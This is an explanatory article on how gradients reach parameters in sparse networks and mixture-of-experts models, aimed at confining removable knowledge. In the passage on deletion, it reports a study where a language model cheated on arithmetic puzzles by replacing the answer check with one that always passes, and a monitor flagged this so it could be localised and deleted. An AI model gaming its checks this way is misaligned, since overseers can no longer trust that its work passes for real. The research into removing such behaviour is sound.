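# How sparse architectures decide which parameters learn from which data

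## How a gradient reaches a parameter, and what can stop it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train one, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error of its output and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. In the simplest design, every parameter helps to process every example, so every example can change every parameter, and any part of the network can store what it learns from one kind of text. Sparse architectures use only some of the parameters for a given input, or allow only some of them to change. A small subnetwork called a router may learn to choose these parameters, or the choice may be random or depend on a label on the data.

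Developers usually make networks sparse to save computation, since a sparse network runs only part of itself for each input. A newer motive is safety. If a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens sat in a known set of parameters, its developer could delete those parameters before release and keep the rest. Whether training can confine knowledge in this way depends first on which parameters the error signal reaches.

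### From the loss to a changed weight

Training reduces the error, which is expressed as a single number called the loss. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how badly it predicted the next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is a derivative, the rate at which the loss would rise if the parameter rose slightly. If the gradient is negative, raising the parameter would lower the loss. A routine called the optimiser then updates the parameter. The simplest kind subtracts the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of −1 moves a parameter from 0.5 to 0.6.

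Most parameters sit deep inside the network and affect the loss only through intermediate values, or activations. Suppose a weight w determines an activation h, h determines the output y, and y determines the loss L. The chain rule gives the gradient of w as a product:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂w

When a value feeds several later computations, each path from it to the loss contributes a product of this kind, and the gradient is the sum of these products. Backpropagation computes this sum efficiently by working back from the loss towards the input one layer at a time, reusing the factors it has already computed.

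A zero anywhere in the product removes that path's contribution to the gradient of every parameter further upstream (nearer the input). *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) generalizes this into a weighted chain rule, which multiplies each link in the chain by a factor chosen for each data point. A factor of 1 everywhere gives ordinary backpropagation, 0 cuts the link, a fraction weakens it, and a negative number reverses the direction of learning. The forward pass, in which the network computes its output, is unchanged.

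A batch is the group of examples used for one optimiser step. Its loss is normally the sum of the examples' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and the factors can therefore differ between examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same additivity in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

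### Where the parameters sit in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The residual stream, which holds one vector for each token, runs through the whole stack. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how every component reads from this stream and adds an update back to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. The other main component of a block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Its first weight matrix turns the stream's vector into a longer list of hidden units, and its second, the down-projection, turns those units back into an update for the stream.

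Each hidden unit thus has its own weights in both matrices, with one set for its input and another for its output. This makes hidden units, like attention heads, convenient to set apart. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in every block of a small model for the knowledge they meant to remove.

Blocking the gradient at one MLP's hidden units stops only the paths through those units. Earlier blocks still receive gradients through the residual stream.

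### Switching a branch off, or only detaching it

A network with two weights can show how the main ways of blocking a gradient differ. Let y = a·x + b·x, with input x = 1, weights a = b = 0.5, a target of 2 and the loss ½(y − 2)². The output is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − 2 = −1, and since x is 1, each weight receives a gradient of −1.

A forward gate multiplies part of a network by zero while the network computes its output. With branch b gated off, the output drops to 0.5 and y − 2 becomes −1.5, so a receives a gradient of −1.5. Weight b receives 0 because the gate's zero lies on its only path to the loss. Any mask inside the forward computation forces the same pattern of zeros on the gradient coming back. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) uses this to cut the traffic between processors. Dropout, which switches units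 off at random during training, is a forward gate, and so is the router in a mixture-of-experts model when it leaves a subnetwork out.

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it. The documentation for the numerical library JAX gives the example of squaring 3, which produces 9 with a derivative of 6. With a stop-gradient around the 3, the result is still 9, but the derivative is 0 because JAX treats the 3 as a constant. The software library PyTorch calls the same operation detach, and its *torch.Tensor.detach* page defines it as returning a tensor cut off from the current graph of computations. Applying a stop-gradient to branch b keeps the output at 1, so a still receives a gradient of −1, while b receives 0.

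If training continues in small equal steps until the error vanishes, the three versions of the network end up in different places:

| Branch b during training | First output | First gradient of a | First gradient of b | Final value of a | Final output with b deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gated off | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Detached | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

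Weight b learns nothing in either blocked version, but a learns something different in each. With b gated off, a has to reach the target alone. With b detached, b still contributes a fixed 0.5, so a learns only the remainder, and the output falls short if b is later deleted. A detached branch therefore still affects what the other branch learns. Co-adaptation is the dependence of one part on another that was active while it learned.

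Cloud and colleagues consider this separation of where learning happens from where computation happens a strength of their method. When a region already supplies a useful feature in the forward pass, it reduces the error and so weakens the gradient that would teach the rest of the network the same feature. In the toy network, the gradient shrinks from −1.5 to −1. This helps keep knowledge in one place, but it also makes the remaining parts depend on that region. A designer who plans to delete b therefore has to make sure that a is also trained without it.

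### Masking an activation, or masking a weight

Two weights in series show the difference between the gradient a weight receives and the gradient passed back through it, which parallel branches don't show. Let y = w2·w1·x, with x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, and the same target and loss. The activation between the weights is h = w1·x = 0.5, the output is 1, and y − 2 is again −1. Backpropagation gives w2 a gradient of −1 · h = −1 · 0.5 = −0.5. It multiplies −1 by w2 to get the gradient at h, which is −2, then multiplies that by x to get the gradient for w1, which is −2 · 1 = −2.

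Multiplying the gradient at h by zero, or placing a stop-gradient there, leaves weight w1 with no gradient. Any layers before w1 in the same chain would also receive none. Weight w2 comes after h, so it still receives a gradient of −0.5.

A mask on the gradient of w2 alone has the opposite effect. Backpropagation runs in full, the software then overwrites w2's gradient with zero, and w1 still receives its −2. Either way the network can go on to fit the target, in the first case by moving w2 to 4 and in the second by moving w1 to 1. The mask changes only where the lesson ends up. (A forward gate that sets h to zero would idle both weights: w1 because the gate blocks its path, w2 because its gradient is a multiple of h.)

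The chain is a miniature MLP, where w1 corresponds to the first matrix, h to a hidden unit and w2 to the down-projection. Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to activations. In code, they replace an activation h with m·h + (1 − m)·detach(h), which equals h for any m but multiplies the gradient passing back through it by m. The method adds little computation, and because each example has its own activations, examples in the same batch can have different masks.

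Shilov and colleagues object that masking activations changes the gradients of all the upstream parameters, including some that the designer wanted to train, and lets the down-projection continue learning from data that the designer wanted to keep out, as w2 does above. Their method computes every gradient normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. In their tests on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance than activation masking between what the model kept and what it lost. An ordinary training program sums each parameter's gradient over the whole batch, so their method has to keep examples that need different masks separate until it has applied the masks.

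### Why a weight can move on a zero gradient

So far, this section has treated the optimiser as only subtracting a multiple of the current gradient from each weight. Commonly used optimisers also keep a memory of past gradients, so a weight can change even when its current gradient is zero.

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced the optimiser that underlies much current practice. For each parameter, the optimiser keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v, apart from a small constant and a correction for the first steps. With the default settings, the new m is 0.9 times the old m plus 0.1 times the current gradient. When the gradient drops to zero, m therefore keeps nine tenths of its value at each step, and the parameter continues to move.

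According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimiser takes its step when a parameter's gradient is zero but skips the parameter when the gradient is None, meaning absent. A contributor with the username ptrblck demonstrated the difference in a PyTorch forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*. After some steps with ordinary and hand-set gradients, the optimiser moved a weight from −2.6148 to −3.1908 even though its gradient was exactly zero. When the gradient was None, the weight did not move.

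Weight decay also changes parameters that receive no gradient. It pulls every weight towards zero, a standard precaution against overfitting. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated this pull from the gradient in a variant of Adam called AdamW. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the form that PyTorch uses, in which each step multiplies the weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Shilov and colleagues trained their story models with a learning rate of 0.005 and a coefficient of 0.1. At those values, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about 61 per cent of its size in a thousand steps.

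Neither leftover momentum nor weight decay by itself carries forbidden knowledge into a protected weight. The momentum comes from earlier examples that the weight was allowed to learn from, and the decay does not depend on the current text. This holds only if the mask acts before the optimiser updates its averages, which is the order Shilov and colleagues use. If the optimiser instead received the full gradient and the program cancelled only the finished step, the forbidden gradient would remain in m, and later steps would apply part of it.

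Adam also interferes with masks meant to weaken or strengthen learning. If all of a parameter's gradients are multiplied by a constant c, m and √v are both multiplied by c, so their ratio is unchanged. Reducing a parameter's gradients to a tenth throughout training therefore has practically no effect on how far it moves. The exact condition, given in *Unit Scaling* (2023), is that the factor is positive and the same at every step. A mask that depends on the data does not meet this condition, so Adam does not undo its selectivity, though it tends to undo the mask's effect on the average size of the gradients.

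On examples that a monitor had flagged as misbehaviour, Ward and colleagues multiplied the gradient of one set of parameters by 0 and that of another set by 2. Adam would have cancelled the resulting change in each set's overall gradient scale, so they computed m from the masked gradient and v from the unmasked gradient.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that Muon is the main optimiser for open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes, with AdamW kept for certain parameter groups such as embeddings. DeepSeek (2026) lists Muon among the main features of its V4 models. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as treating a weight matrix as a collection of separate numbers. Muon instead computes one update for the whole matrix, so masking some rows can change the updates to other rows. Shilov and colleagues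 and Ward and colleagues used AdamW, so their results do not establish how the same masks would behave under Muon.

### Receiving a gradient, storing a capability, losing it by deletion

In research on removing knowledge from models, forget data are the texts whose knowledge a developer wants to be able to remove, and retain data are the texts whose knowledge should stay. Real collections also contain a large unlabelled portion that mixes the two. Ablation sets chosen parameters or activations to zero after training to remove their contribution. Two other approaches don't require the knowledge to be in a designated part of the network. Data filtering leaves the forget data out of the training set. Post-hoc unlearning further trains a model that has already seen all the data to remove or suppress what it learned, for instance by corrupting its internal representations of the forget data.

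Gates and masks during training are meant to prepare a model for ablation. Parameters that received the gradient from the forget data may not store the capability, and even if they do, deleting them may not remove it. People usually assume that both steps follow once they know which parameters received the gradient.

Parameters can receive all the gradient for a skill but store little of the skill itself. Cloud and colleagues suggest this may happen when fine-tuning updates only a small part of a trained network, because the tuned parameters may merely activate abilities already latent in the rest. They also distinguish a capability, the processing a behaviour requires, from a disposition, the processing that decides whether the behaviour occurs. For an agent in a grid of coloured tiles, finding the shortest path to the red tile is a capability, and heading for red when blue is also available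 is a disposition. Deleting the parameters behind a disposition can stop the behaviour while leaving the capability intact. A network can also depend on a parameter that receives no gradient, as it did on the detached weight b, whose value was 0.5.

Even when one set of parameters learns a behaviour, other parameters may learn it too. Ward and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by cheating, for example by replacing the test of its answer with one that always succeeds. In a control run, both sets learned from every attempt, and the model still cheated on roughly 22 per cent of attempts after the researchers deleted one set, because the remaining neurons had also received gradients from the cheating. When the researchers confined the gradients from flagged attempts to the set marked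 for deletion, the cheating rate after deletion was close to zero.

Damage after ablation is also weak evidence. In the toy network with both branches open, deleting b halves the output, even though a has learned the same thing as b. Experimenters therefore compare the rise in loss on forget data with the rise on retain data. Many also run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the ablated model on a little forget data and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Cloud and colleagues cite work by Lo and colleagues in which models quickly relearned a concept they had lost through pruning, the deletion of selected parts of a trained network.

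## Mixture-of-experts models, where a learned router picks the experts that learn

Most sparse language models contain forward gates controlled by learned parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel subnetworks called experts replace the MLP in some or all blocks, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Unchosen experts get no gradient from that token, so the router determines which experts learn from which text.

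### From separate networks to sparse layers

*Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) traces mixture-of-experts models to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, who combined several separate networks and used each for a different subset of the training cases. In 2013 Yoshua Bengio, Nicholas Léonard and Aaron Courville studied conditional computation, which runs only the parts of a network selected for the current input. They asked how to train a gate that is either on or off and so has no useful derivative. Several methods for training routers still use one of their answers, the straight-through estimator.

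Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made the idea work at scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so the researchers switched whole subnetworks on and off. An expert that handles only some of the examples gets a batch too small to process efficiently, so they pooled batches from many machines. In one series of language models, they kept four experts active per word and computation roughly constant. The version with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) 24 per cent lower than baselines with the same computation. *Switch Transformers* (2021) simplified the design to one expert per token.

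Mixture-of-experts is the standard design in 2026 among large models with public weights. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) compares ten such models, which have 4 to 120 billion parameters and include OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5. One Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token, so it uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a trillion parameters and also runs 8 experts per token. The developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures.

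### The gradients from a single token

Let x be the vector for one token as it enters the layer. The router multiplies x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert i a score z_i. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, the set S, and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted sum of what those experts compute:

g_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(z_j)

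y = Σ_{i in S} g_i · E_i(x)

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the gradients of such a layer. Write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to y. For an expert in S, the chain rule gives

gradient at the expert's output = g_i · δ

gradient of the expert's score = g_i · δ · (E_i(x) − y)

where the last product is a dot product if the outputs are vectors. For an expert outside S, both are zero. The weight g_i therefore scales everything a chosen expert learns from the token, and the router learns only by comparing each chosen expert's output with the mixture.

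Take four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and let k be 2. The two highest scores give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each expert output a single number, and let the loss be ½(y − 2)², so that the target is 2:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Gradient at the output | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.73 | 1 | −0.34 | +0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | 3 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
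| C | 0 | 0 | would be 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | would be 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer outputs 1.54, so δ is −0.46. The gradient pushes both active experts to raise their outputs in proportion to their weights, so A gets the larger push. A training step also lowers A's score and raises B's, because more weight on B would bring the output closer to 2. Expert C would have output exactly 2, but the layer never computed C's output, so the gradient does not reflect this.

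The gradients for C and D are zero only for this token in this layer. Other tokens in the batch may select C and D, and an optimiser with momentum or weight decay can change an expert's weights even when no token in the batch selects it.

Some models, such as the open model OLMoE, calculate the weights over all the experts and keep the top ones unchanged. In the four-expert example, the top two weights are then 0.64 and 0.24, and the combined output is 1.35. C's score does get a gradient, because it appears in the denominator of every weight. That gradient is +0.08, so a training step would lower C's score. The gradient doesn't depend on C's own output. It is positive because the combined output was too small, and lowering the scores of idle experts raises the weights of the active ones.

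When the router chooses only one expert, the choice of formula determines whether the prediction loss trains the router. Renormalising divides exp(z) by itself, so the weight is 1 whatever the score. In the equations above, y then equals E_i(x), so their difference is zero. The expert still gets the full gradient, but the router gets none from the prediction loss. Switch Transformers avoid this by multiplying the expert's output by its weight among all experts, which would be 0.64 for A. When Liu and colleagues removed this factor from a Switch model trained to translate English into German, the model trained markedly worse, and with six experts it also became less stable.

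### The same output can train different experts

Jin and colleagues show that a model's token probabilities don't reveal which experts are learning. In their example, two experts would give identical outputs for a token, and the router swaps one for the other at the same weight. The model's prediction stays the same, but the gradient goes to different parameters.

In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the responses and another calculates the gradients, and the two may differ in numerical precision or hold slightly different versions of the weights. The resulting small differences in router scores can send the same token to different experts. One method, Rollout Routing Replay, makes the training program reuse the choices recorded during generation. The gradient then goes to the recorded experts, even where the current router would have chosen others. Jin and colleagues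 instead kept the current router's choices, discarded the 8 per cent of responses on which the two programs disagreed most, and applied a standard correction for changed token probabilities. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, with generation and training running at different speeds, their best accuracy averaged 4.5 points higher than with replay and 5.5 points higher than with the standard correction alone.

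When the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding error can decide which of them stores a fact. This makes it harder to confine knowledge to chosen parameters.

### How experts fall out of use

Expert weights start out random, so any early advantage is partly luck. The router raises the scores of chosen experts that do better than the mixture. Those experts then get more tokens and improve further, while experts that aren't chosen stay unchanged. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts for every input and described the imbalance as self-reinforcing.

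In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) quantify how the router's choices affect an expert's training. If the router selects an expert with probability p, the expert receives p·T updates on average over T steps, and its average gradient is also scaled by p. An expert that handles 1% of tokens therefore learns from 1% of the data. An expert that is never selected (p = 0) keeps its initial weights, apart from any weight decay, and takes up memory without contributing.

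With renormalised weights, an idle expert is unlikely to recover. Its row of the router gets no gradient from tokens routed to other experts, so its score for a token changes only if earlier layers alter x. It may still enter the top k if an active expert's score falls below its own, but it will be untrained, while the other experts have had many updates.

Researchers use "collapse" both for this loss of active experts and for a different fault, in which experts or their router scores become too similar. Do et al. report collapse in the second sense in all ten models they tested, so their result doesn't mean that those models have many unused experts.

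### Balancing the load

The usual remedy for uneven routing is to add a balancing loss to the prediction loss. Shazeer and colleagues summed the weights the router gave each expert over a batch and penalised variation between these sums. Experts with equal sums can still receive different numbers of tokens, since one may get a few tokens at high weight and another many at low weight. The team therefore also penalised variation in the number of tokens each expert receives.

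A count has no useful derivative, so they replaced it with a smooth estimate of the probability that an expert would make the top k if its score contained random noise. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses the same estimate. In the four-expert example, with noise of standard deviation 1, C's probability is 0.16 because its score is one unit below the second-highest score. The balancing loss can therefore send a gradient to C's score even when C does not run.

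A later and simpler form, set out in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025), multiplies two quantities for each expert and adds up the products:

balancing loss = α · Σ_i r_i · p_i

Here r_i is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, p_i is the average probability the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient flows only through p_i and equals α·r_i. If three quarters of a batch went to A and one quarter to B, the loss would push A's probability down three times as hard as B's. It would not push C and D directly, but their probabilities would rise because all four must add up to 1. *Switch Transformers* used an α of 0.01 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.00001.

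A balancing loss changes the router, which later sends the experts different tokens, but it gives the experts' own parameters no direct gradient. Because the loss depends on how tokens are distributed and not on prediction error, it may move a token away from the expert best suited to it. It also discourages the router from concentrating a subject in a few experts. If every small batch has to be balanced separately, the router must spread a batch full of computer code over all the experts. Measuring the balance across all the machines in a training run relaxes this constraint, since code can then go to a few experts while other text goes to the rest. Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, found that measuring it this way substantially improved their ordinary models.

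Bias-based balancing, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its V3 model, avoids the additional loss. The software adds a bias to each expert's score before ranking, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones, but calculates the weights from the original scores. In the example, a bias of 1.5 would move C ahead of B. A and C, with original scores of 2 and 0, would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. C would then learn from the token, though at only about an eighth of full strength, and no balancing gradient would disturb the router. In a test by Panda and colleagues, a model with bias-based balancing reached a perplexity of 24.22 after 10 billion tokens, compared with 23.48 for their own method with a balancing loss.

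In fine-tuning, He and colleagues used the bias for the opposite purpose, to push experts that were less useful for the task further towards inactivity. They also kept two experts active for every token, with weights that still depended on the input. The factor p does not apply to these two, so they receive gradients from all the data. The method improved average scores in mathematics and common-sense reasoning by at least 2.5 per cent over earlier fine-tuning methods. The permanently active experts are useful because they learn from every subject, which would also make them poorly suited to holding knowledge that is meant to be removable.

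A capacity limit is the maximum number of tokens an expert may process. *Switch Transformers* sets it at the number of tokens per batch divided by the number of experts, times a safety margin called the capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can process 160 tokens. If the router sends 300 tokens to the same expert, the layer drops 140 of them, so they skip the expert and continue along the residual stream. In a model that uses one expert per token, those 140 train no expert in that layer, and whether a given token is among them depends on the other tokens in its batch. *GRIN* (2024) describes a model with 42 billion parameters that its developers trained without dropping tokens.

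*Intern-S1-Pro* uses a stricter arrangement. It divides the experts into eight groups, one per device, and the router picks the best expert in each group. Each token therefore trains one expert on every device, so the load is exactly equal across devices but can still be uneven among the experts within a group. The router also cannot send a token only to experts in the same group.

In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. All experts get the same amount of training data, but some tokens go to several experts and others to none, so the experts in a layer may learn nothing from a passage. The ranking also compares tokens with later ones in the text, which don't exist yet when a model is generating output. One variant gives each expert a running threshold and accepts every token that scores above it, so the choice no longer depends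 on the rest of the batch.

### Estimating what an idle expert would have done

Balancing keeps experts in use, but it does not show which expert would have been better for a token. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of the layer's output into two terms. The first reflects changes in the weights of the chosen experts, and the second reflects changes in which experts the router chooses. Ordinary training leaves out the second term, which is zero as long as the router's ranking of experts stays the same and undefined where two scores tie. The ordinary gradient is therefore exact away from ties, but only for steps too small to change the ranking.

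If the router samples its experts at random, the expected loss varies smoothly with the probability of choosing each expert, so its gradient can be estimated. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates this gradient from the loss after each sampled choice. Liu and colleagues note that these estimates are correct on average but very noisy, and that earlier work found such methods ineffective for mixture-of-experts models.

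The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice in the forward pass but computes the backward pass as if all the probabilities had passed through unchanged. In the version of the four-expert example without renormalised weights, ordinary training gave C's score a gradient of +0.08. If the backward pass includes the outputs of all four experts, the gradient becomes −0.03, so a training step now raises the score of C, the expert that would have been right. However, getting this gradient requires running every expert, which gives up the computation saved by sparse routing.

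DenseMixer, which Yao, Cui and colleagues (2025) released for fine-tuning, also runs the idle experts in the forward pass. It uses their outputs only for the router's gradient and leaves the finished model as sparse as before. According to *DenseMixer*, this raised OLMoE's average score over several tasks from 35.4 to 38.4. A control that ran all the experts but kept the ordinary gradient reached only 36.1, so most of the gain came from the new gradient. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the average gain was about 1.5 points. The method needed 1.46 times as much computation on that model, and training runs took 9 to 33 per cent longer across the models tested.

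Panda and colleagues' method, Default MoE, replaces each idle expert's output with a running average of its past outputs, and uses these averages in both the layer's output and the router's gradient. The model needed 9 per cent fewer tokens to reach a given perplexity, and training was between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent slower. Benchmark gains were smaller. The average score rose from 46.9 to 47.9 with one of 8 experts active, and from 49.4 to 49.5 with 4 of 32. An average over all previous tokens is also a rough estimate of what an expert would output for the current token.

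SparseMixer, by Liu and colleagues, samples and runs a single expert. It estimates how much the loss would change if that expert's contribution fell to zero, using the slope of the loss halfway between its full contribution and zero. To get that slope, it halves the expert's output in the forward pass whenever the sampled expert is not the one the router scored highest. In the translation test, the model trained with SparseMixer needed 40 to 50 per cent fewer updates to match an ordinary Switch model, with no measurable increase in time per update. *GRIN* applies a second version of SparseMixer to its 42-billion-parameter model.

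Panda and colleagues had less success with SparseMixer. It gave a higher perplexity than ordinary routing after 24 billion tokens, and they cite its developers' observation that it lags for the first 500 billion. Several router methods also showed smaller gains in their tests than in the original papers. They suggest this is because a balancing loss computed across all machines had already provided much of the same improvement. A comparison against a poorly balanced model can therefore overstate the value of a better gradient.

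ProbMoE samples whole sets of k experts. It calculates exactly how likely each expert is to be in the set and sends the gradient through these probabilities, which depend on all the scores. Only the sampled experts run. Zhao and colleagues compared it with other methods by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 60 routed experts per layer, four of them active, and took the other methods' scores from DenseMixer's published results:

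| Training of the router | School mathematics | Law | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 53.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary gradient | 53.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Default MoE | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 38.4 |
| SparseMixer | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 41.0 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 44.4 |

The frozen router did as well as the ordinary gradient or better on three of the four tasks, so the signal from the chosen experts alone was of little use in this setting. SparseMixer's near-zero scores may reflect the effect of adding random choices to a router that had always picked the top experts, more than the method's value in training from scratch. Zhao and colleagues tested ProbMoE only in fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well it works in training from scratch. ProbMoE also spread tokens more evenly over the experts,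 which uses the model's capacity better but leaves each subject less concentrated in particular experts.

*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) also samples the experts and gets an unbiased estimate of the router's gradient from a single forward pass.

These methods mainly improve the router's signal, and the idle experts' own weights usually still get no gradient. Zhao and colleagues describe DenseMixer as also updating the idle experts, but according to DenseMixer's own paper, it calculates no gradients for them. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) does train them, by running all the experts throughout training and only a few afterwards. An additional loss balances use across the experts while concentrating each token's weight on a few of them. Each expert learns from every token in proportion to the weight it receives for that token, so the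 division of data between experts is a matter of degree.

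## What the experts hold, with learned routing and with experts assigned by domain

Dividing tokens by subject is only one of many ways for a router to lower the prediction loss and balance the load. Knowledge of a subject may therefore not be confined to a few experts that a developer could delete.

### Experts that divide clustered data

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, proved that experts can divide data among themselves without cluster labels if the data fall into clear clusters. In their proof, each input is a collection of patches, as in an image, and belongs to one of K clusters. One patch identifies the cluster. Another gives the input's label, +1 or −1, as the sign of a vector specific to that cluster. A distractor patch contains a different cluster's label vector with a random sign, and the remaining patches are noise.

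Once the cluster is known, the sign of one vector gives the label. But a single network that processes each patch separately and adds up the results can't use the cluster patch to tell the label from the distractor. If the strengths of the label and the distractor follow the same distribution, it misclassifies at least one input in eight, however many neurons it has.

The mixture does better because its experts specialise before its router does. The router's weights start at zero, so at first random noise in its scores makes it choose experts almost evenly. The experts differ only in their random initial weights, which make each respond slightly more to one cluster's label vector than to the others. The experts cube their neurons' inputs, and because the derivative of z³ is 3z², a stronger response produces a larger gradient, which widens the difference. The router then learns to recognise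 the cluster patches and sends each cluster to experts that already classify it well. By the end of training, the experts form K groups, one per cluster, and the error on new data is close to zero.

In a simulation with four clusters and eight experts, each expert started with about 2,000 of the 16,000 inputs. After training, four experts each received one entire cluster and the other four received no inputs. Linear experts, which skip the cubing, could in principle solve the task, but in a comparable simulation the clusters stayed mixed among them and they reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.5 per cent for the cubing experts.

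The theorem assumes more experts than clusters, orthogonal signal vectors, and an update rule that gives every expert the same step size however few inputs it receives. The last assumption removes much of the self-reinforcing imbalance that Shazeer and colleagues observed. The experts are small image networks that receive whole inputs, whereas a language model routes each token separately. Even in this favourable setting, random initial weights determine which expert gets which cluster, so a developer would have to find out after training which expert had learned a given cluster.

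### What routers respond to in text

A typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts. Text contains far more fine-grained topics, constructions and patterns of reasoning than that, so each expert has to handle several (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). These may be related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated.

Early studies mostly failed to find experts that specialised in a subject. Lasy and colleagues list Barret Zoph and colleagues (2022) among those who struggled to find clear patterns. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a split in later findings. Jiang and colleagues (2024), studying the open model Mixtral, and Xue and colleagues (2024), studying the open model OpenMoE, linked routing to particular tokens or to syntax, while the developers of OLMoE and of DeepSeek's models reported experts for broad subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization*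 (2026) notes that early multilingual studies found experts for particular languages, but that routing in general-purpose models only weakly matches subjects people would recognise.

Experts can also duplicate one another. In 2024 Dai and colleagues designed DeepSeekMoE to reduce this redundancy. They divided the layer into many small experts and added a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others would not each have to learn common knowledge.

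In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens and grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by how the router treated them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document fell into many groups. A passage on virology would therefore train many experts, and each would also learn from unrelated text.

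Lasy and colleagues measured how many subjects each expert covers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them among about 50 topics. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one topic. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 topics in a late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the inputs to an expert are somewhat related but span many subjects. The analysis assigned each feature to at most one expert, so it doesn't show how many experts share a subject.

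They suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference because they seldom occur in the same text. If that is right, the pressure towards efficiency makes it harder for a developer to reserve an expert for dangerous knowledge alone.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in a mixture-of-experts model, while ordinary models usually needed more, and the difference was larger in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. However, they selected the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent there. The results therefore don't rule out that other experts hold the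 same knowledge.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at the hidden units, or neurons, inside experts. They measured the importance of neuron i to a set of texts as

importance = √( Σ_t (p_t · a_{i,t})² ) · ‖w_i‖

where p_t is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on token t, a_{i,t} is the neuron's activation, and ‖w_i‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron writes to the layer's output. A neuron scores highly only if the router uses its expert, the neuron is active, and its output is large enough to matter.

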